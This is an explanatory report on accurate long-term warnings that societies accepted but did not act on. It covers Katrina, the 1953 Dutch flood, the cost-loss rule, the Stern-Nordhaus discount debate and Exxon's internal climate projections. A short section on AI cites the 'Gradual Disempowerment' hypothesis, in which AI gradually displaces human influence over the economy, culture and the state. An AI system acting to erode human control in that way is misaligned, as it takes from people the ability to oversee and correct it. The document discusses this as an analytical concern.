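# Accurate long-term warnings that societies accepted and still failed to act on

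## What counts as an accepted warning that was not acted on

Some warnings of serious harm are accurate, arrive years ahead and convince the people able to act on them, yet the harm still happens. One of the better-known cases is Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005. In 2001, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had ranked a hurricane striking the city among the three most likely and most catastrophic disasters facing the country. According to Irons (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise*, there is little dispute that local, state and federal leaders knew how vulnerable the levees were.

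In this report, a warning is a forecast of a specific harm, given publicly or privately, early enough for someone to reduce the harm. Getting from forecast to prevention takes seven steps, and a failure at any one of them can allow the harm to happen.

| Link | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Issued | Someone states the forecast to others |
| Accurate | The forecast matches what happens, given what people did or did not do in the meantime |
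| Heard | The forecast reaches people able to act, and they notice it |
| Believed (acceptance) | Those people think it true; acceptance runs from private belief to official endorsement |
| Given priority | The risk ranks high enough against other uses of attention, money and political effort (pollsters call this salience) |
| Turned into commitment | Money, law or enforceable duties back the endorsement; a declaration or a plan does not count |
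| Sufficient | The action is large and early enough to prevent most of the forecast harm |

An accepted warning that people did not act on, or acted on too weakly, passes the first four links but fails at one of the last three. Inaction or weak action is not always a mistake, because prevention can cost more than the expected loss (the cost-loss test).

### How a warning fails at each link

Experts sometimes don't issue a warning at all. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, quotes Jonathan Ball, a British professor, on the early weeks of COVID-19. Ball thought in hindsight that some scientists should have gone on the BBC to say that hundreds of thousands of people would die, but "none of us thought this was a particularly constructive thing to do". Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, argue for a clearer distinction between signs of trouble and warnings. By that standard,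 worrying infection figures are only a sign until somebody tells a minister what they imply.

The 2009 swine flu warnings don't meet the accuracy criterion, because the disease turned out much milder than expected, and critics accused the British government of overreacting. Accuracy is harder to judge when people do respond, because successful prevention makes a warning look exaggerated (the preparedness paradox). Judging such a warning fairly requires considering what would have happened without the response. Forecasts can also be right about the kind of disaster but wrong about its scale. In 2001 the *Houston Chronicle* reported scientists' fears that a hurricane would strand at least 250,000 people in New Orleans and kill one in ten of them. The city did flood, but the death toll was far smaller.

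An accurate warning may not reach the people at risk. In November 1570 the authorities in Bergen op Zoom, in the Netherlands, warned of a very high flood on the morning before a storm surge came ashore, but the message did not reach most of the victims. Modern officials tend instead to receive warnings from every side. Meyer points out that these usually come with a request for more spending, so officials learn to look for the interest behind each claim. That habit can keep them from believing an accurate warning that does reach them. Meyer cites a *New York Times* investigation suggesting that officials discounted some early coronavirus warnings because they suspected political bias over China.

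Governments often believe a warning without making it a priority. In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, the geographer Jared Diamond (2003) reports that a friend close to the Bush administration told him its leaders had a "90-day focus" after the 2000 elections. Diamond explains that they discussed only problems that might become disasters within 90 days. The account is second-hand, but it describes a very short time horizon, meaning how far ahead an institution's incentives make it look. An electoral term or a budget year is a more usual horizon. Slow harm, which builds up in small steps over years with no single moment that forces a response, can stay beyond such a horizon indefinitely.

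Bazerman notes in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* that individuals often prefer $20,000 today to $24,000 in a year, even though waiting would earn them a very good return of 20 percent. Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, can explain this choice more easily than ordinary discounting of the future.

Societies often promise to act without committing to it. After a severe drought in the 1960s, the citizens of Tucson, Arizona, swore to manage their water better, but within a decade or two the city was building golf courses again. Diamond attributes this to forgetting, though a promise is also easy to forget when no law or budget backs it. The United States refused to ratify the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gas emissions, and Bazerman blames that refusal for the treaty's failure to meet its objectives. Kyoto is only partly a failure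 of commitment, however, because President George W. Bush, by Diamond's account in 2003, was still not convinced that the world was warming.

In New Orleans, the failure came at the last step. Congress had authorised hurricane protection for the city in 1965, so money and law were in place for forty years. But the project was designed only for Category 3 storms, and the wetlands that shielded the coast were disappearing. One local levee manager estimated in 2002 that the Gulf of Mexico was in effect 20 miles closer than in 1965. The levees also had design flaws. Irons reports testimony to Congress that the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built them, had not sufficiently considered the weak soil under the canal banks. Irons classed Katrina as a Category 4 hurricane, but meteorologists later revised its strength at landfall to Category 3, so the system failed against roughly the strength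 of storm that Congress had meant it to withstand.

A response can also be large enough but come too late. Diamond describes 32 foxes that somebody had reportedly released in Tasmania. In March 2002, environmentalists begged the government to exterminate them before the July breeding season. The government committed a million dollars in June, when there could soon be perhaps 128 foxes. The example still shows how delay can make a problem larger, although biologists have since disputed whether foxes ever established themselves in Tasmania.

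### Disbelieved warnings, unforeseen harms and short-notice alarms

Accepted warnings need to be kept separate from disbelieved ones, such as Cassandra's accurate prophecies in Greek myth. Better evidence or a more credible messenger might change the outcome when officials reject an accurate warning, but more evidence does much less when they already believe it.

Some cases are hard to classify, such as the Dutch flood of 1 February 1953, when a storm surge drowned nearly 2,000 people. Johan van Veen, an engineer at Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch public works agency, had warned since the 1930s that dikes in the southwest were too low. According to Watersnoodmuseum's *The history of the Delta Works*, his superiors chose to ignore him, and he took to writing as "Dr. Cassandra". Canon van Nederland's *Great Flood of 1953* also says that virtually nobody listened. But a reference entry published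 by EBSCO says that Rijkswaterstaat officials themselves stated in 1943 that most dikes would not hold against high tides, and that the war and then the rebuilding took precedence. That would make the flood a failure of priority. Both versions may be partly right. Officials could have known that the dikes were weak while many residents trusted them because they stood half a metre above the highest known water level. Because acceptance was so uneven, the flood is poor evidence about what happens after people believe a warning.

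Some harms do not count because nobody warned of them. The Vikings who settled Iceland from 871 cleared its forests for pasture, which was safe on the heavy clay of Norway. But Iceland's soil was light volcanic ash, and according to Diamond, half of the topsoil eroded into the ocean within a few generations. Nobody on the island had the experience to predict this.

Short-notice alarms, such as storm warnings, call for evacuation and rescue over hours or days, so electoral terms and budget years have little effect on the response. Katrina involved both short-notice and long-term warnings. President Bush issued a federal declaration on 27 August 2005, before the hurricane reached the coast, and much of the later criticism concerned how slowly FEMA and its parent department used their powers. People died because of those failures. But nobody could have rebuilt the levees in the two days after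 the declaration, and that work needed to be done in the preceding decades.

### Earlier accounts of the problem

The management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins gave the subject its best-known name in their 2004 book *Predictable Surprises*. They define a predictable surprise as a crisis that leaders took no effective action to prevent, even though they "unquestionably had all the data and insight they needed". According to Irons, they look for a problem that leaders know exists and will not solve itself, and that members of the organisation can see getting worse. Fixing it costs a good deal now and brings no immediate benefit. People also tend to keep a status quo that functions, and a minority with something to lose will work against change. Bazerman and Watkins say that prevention requires an organisation to recognise the threat, prioritise it and mobilise resources.

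The category of predictable surprises is wider than accepted warnings. Bazerman counts the attacks of 11 September 2001 as one because the US government knew that hijackers had tried in 1994 to use an Air France plane as a missile, and knew how lax airport screening was. He concedes that no one knew, and arguably no one could have known, that terrorists would use four airliners against New York and Washington. Having the information behind a forecast is much less than believing the forecast, and hindsight makes the two easy to confuse.

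The theory's account of why informed people do nothing is more useful here. Bazerman sorts the obstacles into cognitive, organisational and political ones, and cautions against settling on any single cause. The cognitive obstacles include unrealistic optimism, self-serving judgments about who should pay, and reluctance to spend on a danger that people have not experienced vividly. They also include omission bias, the tendency to mind harm done by acting more than harm done by failing to act. In an experiment he describes, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked participants about a disease expected to kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine whose side effects would kill fewer. Many participants would not accept even one death from the vaccine. A government faces the same reaction when it imposes a sure loss today to prevent a larger one later.

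Diamond covers more ground with four categories, which he admits are fuzzy. A society may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it has arrived, fail to try to solve it, or try and fail. Accepted warnings belong in the last two categories. Diamond calls the failure to try perhaps the most common and most surprising, and he thinks much of it is rational for the few people who profit from the status quo while the losses spread thinly over everyone else. He also suggests psychological denial, citing polls in which people downstream of a high dam fear a burst more the closer they live to it, until the last few miles, where the fear falls to zero. That drop may reflect denial, but people who worry about dams may also choose to live elsewhere.

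In their 2017 book *Warnings*, Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, and R. P. Eddy call experts who give warnings Cassandras. According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke reserves the name for recognised experts who work from data and invite colleagues to prove them wrong. Some of the reasons he gives for inaction involve doubt. Decision-makers want to know which other experts agree, and they struggle to imagine what has never happened before, a difficulty he calls "first occurrence syndrome". Other reasons would apply even if everyone were convinced. At the credit bureau Equifax, Clarke said, a data scientist repeatedly warned that hackers could get in, but several people shared the responsibility for acting on it. Decision-makers may also find the remedy, such as a tax or a regulation, ideologically abhorrent.

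Scholars of conflict prevention call the gap between warning and action the warning-response problem (George and Holl, 1997, *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*). *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010) and *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) treat it as a problem of persuasion. Drawing on cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014, Meyer argues that the literature overestimates how many real warnings leaders received and underestimates how hard it is to persuade anyone. Many warnings were vague or hedged, and the best ones came with options a leader could act on the same day.

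This is a serious challenge to any list of accepted warnings, because some entries will turn out to be weak warnings that leaders never properly took in, but it does not invalidate the whole list. Meyer allows that unreceptive leaders may be the key explanation, and advises healthy scepticism when they say they did not notice or believe a warning. Each case therefore needs evidence from the time that the warning was accepted, such as an official ranking (FEMA's, for New Orleans), an internal memo or a signed endorsement.

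### Why the question matters for AI

Some people expect honest AI systems to warn humans in time if humans are losing control of their own affairs. An honest AI says what it believes to be true and does not mislead, but honesty alone doesn't imply that it has good goals or the power to act. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the hypothesis that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state gradually, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in each. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on human labour and thought. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. People disagree about whether honest warnings would be enough to prevent this, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing the process would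 be enough to stop it. Even if everyone believed the warning, companies that gain from replacing people could use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion.

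## When inaction on an accurate warning is a failure

Many harms that people warn about never happen, so a government that acted on every credible warning would waste a lot of money. Weather forecasters have a simple test for deciding when to act, the cost-loss rule, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protecting a town against a storm costs C, that the unprotected town would lose L if the storm came, and that a forecaster puts the probability of the storm at p. Protection costs C whether or not the storm comes, while doing nothing costs pL on average. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when pL exceeds C, or when p exceeds C/L. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it avoids, which is worth taking whenever the chance of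 the event is above 10 percent. They include human suffering in L, so someone has to assign it a value.

For long-term warnings, L has to be multiplied by two factors. The first is e, the fraction of the harm that action would prevent, because action usually prevents only part of it. The second is a discount factor d, because the harm lies years ahead. It is the value today of avoiding one unit of loss t years from now, and with a yearly discount rate r, d = 1/(1 + r)^t. Action is then worthwhile when p exceeds C/(e × d × L).

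The table shows a case where C is 2, L is 50 and the harm is 30 years away. The last column is for an actor who bears all of C but receives only a tenth of the benefit.

| Assumptions | d | Action pays for society if p is above | Action pays for the actor if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the harm prevented, no discounting | 1 | 4% | 40% |
| Half prevented, no discounting | 1 | 8% | 80% |
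| Half prevented, 1% discount rate | 0.74 | 11% | 108% (never) |
| Half prevented, 3% discount rate | 0.41 | 19% | 194% (never) |

A warning with a 15 percent chance of coming true would justify action at a discount rate of 1 percent but not at 3 percent. At either rate, the actor in the last column never gains by acting, because the break-even probability is above 100 percent. That actor could believe the warning completely and still do better by ignoring it, even though this would leave the group as a whole worse off.

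The rule compares averages, so it works less well for catastrophes than for everyday decisions such as whether to carry an umbrella. Homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fires on average, because a fire could ruin them. A society may reasonably spend more than its average loss to protect itself from ruin too. The thresholds in the table are probably too high for harms from which a society could not recover.

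### Stern, Nordhaus and the discount rate

The best-known argument about the discount rate, d, concerns climate change. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern estimated in a review for the British government that unchecked warming would cost the equivalent of at least 5 percent of world output every year, "now and forever". He called for sharp cuts in emissions at once. The Yale economist William Nordhaus disagreed, arguing in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) that the case for such steep and immediate cuts depended on an extremely low discount rate.

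Two discount rates are easy to confuse. The rate of pure time preference is a yearly discount on people's welfare simply because they live later. Stern set it at 0.1 percent, and Nordhaus's model started at 3 percent. The rate that determines d is the discount on money and goods. To calculate it, economists multiply the growth rate of consumption per person by a number for how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, then add pure time preference. Stern set that number at 1 and expected growth of 1.3 percent, which gives the 1.4 percent rate reported in *Debating Climate Economics* (2019). A simple illustration by Nordhaus, with 2 percent growth, gives 5 percent. Quiggin (2006), in *reviewing the stern review again*, objected to a *New York Times* article implying that Stern hardly discounted future money.

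Damage of $100 a century from now counts as about $25 today at Stern's discount rate of 1.4 percent and about 76 cents at 5 percent. In the worked example, the threshold for acting on a harm 30 years off would be a 12 percent chance at the lower rate and a 35 percent chance at the higher one. For a harm 100 years off, the threshold would be 32 percent at the lower rate, but at the higher rate society should not act even if the harm were certain.

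Stern argued on ethical grounds that future people's welfare should count as much as ours, except for a small discount for the chance that they will never exist. Nordhaus replied that money invested elsewhere earns a return, and that future people will probably be much richer. He calculated from the Stern Review's own growth figures that average consumption would rise from $7,600 a year to $94,000 by 2200, and that severe climate damage would lower the 2200 figure only to about $81,000. He also found that Stern's assumptions could justify absurd sacrifices. Under them, it would be worth giving up 15 percent of a year's world consumption now to fix a problem that would cost 0.01 percent of output every year from 2200 onwards.

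Nordhaus tested the assumption in his own climate model. His usual settings gave an ideal carbon price of about $17 per ton of carbon in 2005. When he cut pure time preference to 0.1 percent, the price rose to $159. When he kept that rate but also assumed that extra money matters much less to richer people, so that the model again matched real interest rates, the price fell back to about $20. A person can therefore value all generations equally and still discount future money heavily. The main question is whether today's market returns should decide how much people now give up for their descendants, which economics alone can't settle. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) was sceptical of Stern's low rate but also thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than they seemed.

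The two sides disagreed mainly about how much to do. Nordhaus called the review's results "fundamentally correct in sign if not in size". He favoured a modest carbon price that would rise to $84 by 2050 and $270 by 2100, and he said that even this would go far beyond what the world was doing. So governments that did almost nothing about emissions in 2006 failed the test at both his discount rate and Stern's.

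### Selection and the cost of false warnings

People remember disasters that someone predicted and tend to forget predictions that came to nothing. This selection effect can make ignoring warnings look much more foolish than it was. If a society received 100 separate warnings, each with a 10 percent chance of coming true and the costs in the worked example, acting on all of them would cost 200. Without action, about ten of the harms would occur. Acting would prevent losses worth 103 today at a 3 percent discount rate, or 185 at 1 percent. Ignoring all 100 warnings would therefore be cheaper, even though about ten disasters would follow accurate warnings.

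Some false alarms fade from memory. In 1960, scientists forecast that overpopulation would bring doomsday on Friday 13 November 2026, but the day passed without incident. Few people now remember the forecast, which DeGeurin (2026) revived a month before the date in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve to death, including at least ten million a year in the 1970s, or at least 100 million over the decade. The actual number for the decade was four to five million, according to a count cited in Smithsonian's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, and war caused most of those deaths. Better seeds, fertiliser and irrigation helped farmers feed a population that has more than doubled since the book came out.

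Ehrlich later said that he had meant his descriptions of famine as scenarios, and the book does call some of them possibilities. The argument that the warning helped to prevent the harm (the preparedness paradox) doesn't work as a defence of his main forecast, because he wrote that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

Many people believed Ehrlich, and some actions in the name of population control did great harm. Indira Gandhi's government in India oversaw more than eight million sterilisations in the year from April 1976, over three times as many as the year before. Smithsonian reports that many Indian states required people to undergo sterilisation to obtain water, electricity, ration cards or medical care. Ehrlich was one influence among several, since the World Bank and other international organisations also promoted programmes to reduce births. He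 supported sterilisation campaigns but denied responsibility for the abuses. When he died in March 2026, a tribute in a leading scientific journal called him a visionary, and Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, attacked the tribute for leaving out his support for coercion. In the cost-loss rule, C therefore has to include the damage that a response can do, which may be much greater than its budget.

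False alarms can also weaken the response to later warnings. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. Sending six villagers out for an hour costs about $60 at modern prices, and a wolf might kill three sheep worth $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. Up to 90 percent of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped listening after two or three false alarms.

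Roulston and Smith then assume that people comply more often when warnings are more reliable. In a simple version of their model, where precautions are cheap, it is best to warn only when the probability is above about 58 percent. That is close to the 60 percent threshold that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. Waiting for such a high probability helps forecasters keep people's trust, but it means they don't warn about many dangers that would be worth acting on. Roulston and Smith think that forecasters should publish probabilities instead and let people apply their own thresholds.

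### Hindsight and the value of waiting

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how likely an event looked beforehand once you know that it happened. A critic who knows that a flood came may assume that its probability had been close to 100 percent, which makes almost any protection seem worth the money. When a harm does not occur, the same bias can make a sensible precaution look like panic.

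The American swine flu campaign of 1976 is an example of the second kind. That February, doctors found that a new influenza virus, similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, had infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. President Gerald Ford accepted a proposal from the Center for Disease Control (CDC) to offer a vaccine to the whole population, budgeted at $137 million. No pandemic followed. According to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), the campaign vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Officials halted it on 16 December, after they found an apparent excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people.

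David Sencer ran the CDC at the time and lost his job over the campaign, so he is not a neutral witness. He and Millar, another insider, argue that officials should prefer doing too much to doing too little if people could die. But they accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate.

The pandemic never arrived, but an estimate made before anyone knew that gives a fairer basis for judging the decision. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) surveyed experts and published their analysis that September. They calculated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion, and assessed vaccination assuming a 10 percent chance of one. The campaign's budget was about 2 percent of that loss, so some response was clearly worthwhile. But at those odds, offering the vaccine to everyone was not the best option, so there was already a good case against it. A programme for adults aged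 25 and over would be justified if more than 59 percent of them accepted the vaccine. In the end, only about a fifth of Americans were vaccinated.

Officials could also wait, which can be better than acting at once even when p is above the threshold. In the worked example, without discounting and with p at 10 percent, acting now prevents an average loss of 2.5 at a cost of 2, a gain of 0.5. If everyone will know for certain within a year whether the harm is coming, a government that waits will pay the 2 only in the one case in ten where it needs to act. Waiting is then better than acting now if late action would still prevent more than 14 percent of the harm. If p is 50 percent, late action would have to prevent more than 46 percent, almost as much as early action does. Waiting is therefore most useful when the harm is unlikely, good information will arrive soon and delay does little damage.

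In 1976 the government could have made the vaccine and waited to inject people. Only the manufacturing was urgent, because manufacturers had finished their production for the season and were about to slaughter the roosters they used to fertilise the eggs. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *Reflections*, a chapter of their study of the affair, argue that officials should have made the vaccine and then waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. One member of the government's advisory committee had recommended stockpiling at the time. Sencer's side feared that the disease would spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. Some sceptical state officials later claimed that they could have completed the vaccinations within two months, though nobody ever had to test that claim.

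A government that decides to wait should state what would end the wait. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend that officials record their assumptions beforehand, along with the evidence that would make them change course. In 1976 the health officials refused to give a numerical probability for a pandemic. As long as they told Ford that one was possible but its probability was unknown, months without a new case gave him no reason to reconsider. The same vagueness can also keep a government from ever acting on a warning.

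### A standard for calling inaction a failure

Inaction on an accurate warning is a failure if it meets all four of these conditions, judged by what decision-makers knew or could readily have found out at the time:

1. The probability was above C/(e × d × L), using estimates that people made before the outcome was known.
2. C and L cover everyone affected, and C includes the likely side effects of acting and the damage that a false alarm would do to trust.
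3. The answer is the same across the range of discount rates that informed people defended at the time. If it changes within that range, the inaction is open to dispute.
4. Waiting was not the better choice. A government that says it was waiting should be able to name the information it expected, and that information had to arrive while action could still prevent much of the harm.

If one actor would have borne all the cost of acting but received only a tenth of the benefit, the failure may belong to the society that left the decision to that actor. Applying the standard rarely requires exact figures. For example, if officials themselves thought a harm was more likely than not, the first condition holds whenever action would have cost less than half the discounted loss it could prevent.

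## Climate projections that proved accurate, including the oil companies' own

Scientists began publishing numerical projections of climate change more than fifty years ago, so the projections can now be checked against decades of temperature records. Some of the best early projections came from scientists at Exxon, an American oil company whose executives told the public for years that the science was too uncertain to justify much action.

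### The warnings from 1979 to 1992

In 1979 the White House asked the US National Academy of Sciences how far to trust existing climate models. A panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, still gave 3°C as its best estimate in 2021, with a narrower range.

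The Charney report also explained that the oceans take up heat slowly, which could hide much of the warming for decades. The foreword concluded that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". By the time more evidence arrived, much of the harm would be unavoidable.

Charney's panel estimated how sensitive the climate was but didn't forecast temperatures year by year. James Hansen, a NASA scientist, did so in June 1988, when he showed the US Senate three projections for different paths of emissions. He said he was 99 percent confident that the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted warming of about 0.3°C per decade if nobody controlled emissions, with a range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C. The world has since warmed by a little over 0.2°C per decade.

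Governments accepted these warnings quickly. At Rio de Janeiro in 1992, more than 150 states signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which set the goal of preventing dangerous human interference with the climate. President George H. W. Bush signed for the United States, and the Senate approved the treaty that October. But rich countries agreed only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and the treaty contained no penalty for failing to do so.

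### Judging the physics apart from the assumed emissions

Every climate projection combines a guess about future emissions with a calculation of how much warming they will cause. The guess depends on economic growth, technology and politics, which physicists have no special ability to predict. A projection can therefore be wrong about the temperature in 2020 even if its physics is right.

Scientists use a quantity called forcing to separate a projection's assumptions about emissions from its estimate of how strongly the climate responds. Forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, in watts per square metre. For CO2, it is about 5.35 × ln(C₁/C₀), where C₀ is the starting concentration and C₁ the later one, so doubling the concentration adds 3.7 watts per square metre. Dividing a projection's warming by its change in forcing, then multiplying by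 3.7, gives the warming it implies for a doubling of CO2 while the climate is still adjusting. Researchers can calculate the same number from observed temperatures and compare the two.

A forecast can be too high even when the climate model behind it may be sound, because the forecast also depends on how fast forcing is expected to grow. If a model implies 1.8°C of warming per doubling of CO2, and forcing is expected to grow by 0.6 watts per square metre per decade, the forecast will be 0.29°C per decade. If forcing grows by only 0.4 watts, the same model gives 0.19°C, so the published forecast was 50 percent too high.

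Hansen's middle projection showed too much warming, largely because he assumed faster growth than occurred in methane and in chlorofluorocarbons, industrial gases that governments soon restricted to protect the ozone layer. Part of his error came from a policy that worked, so it would be unfair to count all of it against him. A projection can also be right partly by luck. According to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, the most accurate early projection was one that J. S. Sawyer of Britain's Met Office published in 1972, but its success was "somewhat fortuitous".

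*Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. NASA reports that ten matched closely. The number rose to 14 after the researchers corrected for the difference between assumed and actual forcing. They found no sign that the models as a group overestimated or underestimated warming.

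The corrected score is more useful to a government deciding what to do, because governments have some control over emissions and mainly need to know what would follow from each emissions path. The models of the 1970s and 1980s were already good enough on that question to act on.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

In 2015, journalists uncovered memos showing that Exxon's scientists had warned executives about global warming since at least 1977. Historians studied the wording of these documents, but *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) was the first systematic check of their numbers.

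"Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections," published in Science in 2023, examined 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications from 1982 to 2014. The internal documents came from public archives, including the company's own. Twelve of the 104 documents contained a projection of future temperature together with the CO2 levels it assumed. Seven were internal memos from 1977 to 1985, and five were scientific publications from 1985 to 2003. The 12 documents contained 16 projections because some graphs showed high, low and central paths for CO2. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside work.

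Supran and his co-authors converted the old graphs into numbers and compared each projection with the average of five temperature records, from the year of publication to 2019 or the projection's last year. They made the comparison twice, first for temperature over time and then with the correction for forcing. A projection counted as accurate if its gap from the observations was within the statistical uncertainty at the 95 percent level.

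Ten of the 16 projections (63 percent) passed the first test, and 12 (75 percent) passed the second. If each graph or table counts once, however many CO2 paths it shows, 10 of 12 (83 percent) passed the first test and 9 of 12 (75 percent) passed the second. The study's headline range of 63 to 83 percent covers both ways of counting. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C for academic and government models of the period.

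The researchers also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's error with the error of assuming no warming. A perfect projection scores 100 percent, and one no better than that assumption scores zero.

| Average skill score | Temperature over time | Corrected for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 projections in Exxon documents | 67% | 67% |
| The 12 from Exxon's own models | 72% | 75% |
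| Academic and government models | 69% | 69% |
| Hansen's three projections of 1988 (range) | 38–66% | 28–81% |

A 1985 projection by Martin Hoffert, an academic, and Brian Flannery of Exxon scored 99 percent on temperature over time. The earliest projection, presented to Exxon's management in 1977, overestimated the warming so much that it scored below zero on both measures. Executives would have had reason to distrust it, but their scientists produced much better projections within five years.

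A 1982 briefing that Exxon marked as proprietary and circulated widely to its managers contained a projection that scored 82 percent. The projection implied that the world would be 1.3°C warmer with CO2 at 600 parts per million than at 450. This is about 3.1°C for each doubling of CO2, almost exactly Charney's figure.

Exxon's scientists also estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation. The median estimate in ten internal reports and one published paper from 1979 to 1985 was 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence. The scientists also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age, and their estimates of how much CO2 people could still emit without passing 2°C overlap with modern ones.

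### What the company told the public

Exxon's public position, according to a 1988 internal memo, was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions regarding the potential enhanced greenhouse effect". In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections relied on "completely unproven" models or on "sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. Two years later he said nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, although Exxon's own scientists had projected the difference in temperature in 1982.

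Exxon's scientists had measured the uncertainty in their projections. Supran and colleagues put it at about 21 percent either way, compared with 16 percent for independent academics, and neither range came close to zero warming. In 2004 ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with Mobil, was still saying that uncertainty limited its ability to determine the human role in recent climate change.

During the 1990s, the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group of oil, coal and car companies that included Exxon, publicly disputed the case for cutting emissions. Its scientific advisers wrote in a 1995 draft primer that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was beyond denial and that the main contrarian theories were unconvincing. In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, convened a group, including an Exxon representative, that wrote a plan to persuade the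 public that climate science was uncertain.

The cost-loss rule helps explain why this strategy was attractive. An oil company would bear much of the cost of cutting emissions and receive little of the benefit, so it had reason not to act even if it believed its scientists. It could also stop a government that followed the rule from acting, either by bringing the government's estimate of the probability of harm below the threshold for action or by making action look more expensive. Neither required convincing anyone that the harm was impossible, and advertisements and lobbying cost much less than leaving oil in the ground.

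The campaign probably had some effect, especially in the United States. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol partly because of the Global Climate Coalition's advice, according to briefing notes for a State Department official who met the coalition in 2001. But the campaign can't account for most of the failure to cut emissions. Much of the growth in emissions since 1990 took place in China and other developing economies, where American advertising had little influence. Governments that fully accepted the science often did little as well, because voters ranked climate below other problems and each country could leave the costs to others.

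### ExxonMobil's reply and the limits of the study

ExxonMobil responded in January 2023 that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. It said its critics had recast well-meant internal debates as a disinformation campaign. Its spokesman also pointed to a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge, Barry Ostrager, cleared the company of securities fraud and praised the diligence of its employees. That case concerned what ExxonMobil had told investors about the costs of future climate rules. Ostrager wrote that he did not mean to absolve the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change.

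The company's more detailed criticism concerned an earlier study from 2017, in which Supran and Oreskes compared the wording of its internal documents and its advertisements. Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist hired by ExxonMobil, objected to how they had chosen and classified the texts, and Vijay Swarup, a company vice-president, published a critical comment in 2020. One fair complaint is that many of the advertisements came from Mobil before the merger, while the early research came from Exxon. These objections have less force against the 2023 study, which relies mostly on numbers. The quotations from Raymond and Tillerson also come from men who ran the merged company.

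Supran and Oreskes are not neutral. The paper discloses that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in those companies. The Rockefeller Family Fund, a critic of ExxonMobil, helped pay for the research. PIK's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* quotes Supran calling the result a "nail-in-the-coffin" for the company's defence. Still, the projections are public, and anyone can repeat the comparison.

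The method has weaknesses too:

- The 16 projections are far from independent. Seven came from one model and four from another, so the percentages rest on a small number of separate efforts.
- A projection with wide error bars passes the accuracy test more easily. Only three of the 12 sets of projections had no error bars, and two of those three failed on temperature over time.
- Assuming no warming is an easy benchmark to beat. A projection of only half the true warming would still score about 50 percent.
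- Nobody outside the company knows whether its files contain other, worse projections.

None of this weakens the main finding much, because Exxon's average was almost the same as that of independent scientists. But the finding also limits what Exxon can be said to have hidden. If its scientists knew only as much as academic and government scientists, governments had the same knowledge. The projection that scored 99 percent appeared in a volume published by the US Department of Energy. Exxon's offence, if it committed one, was to publicly contradict what its scientists had found, when officials could have read the same results themselves.

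### Emissions and warming since 1990

Emissions kept rising after governments accepted the warning. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), on the latest Emissions Gap Report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), puts total greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, more than 50 percent higher than in 1990. Growth averaged 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and has averaged 0.8 percent since 2016.

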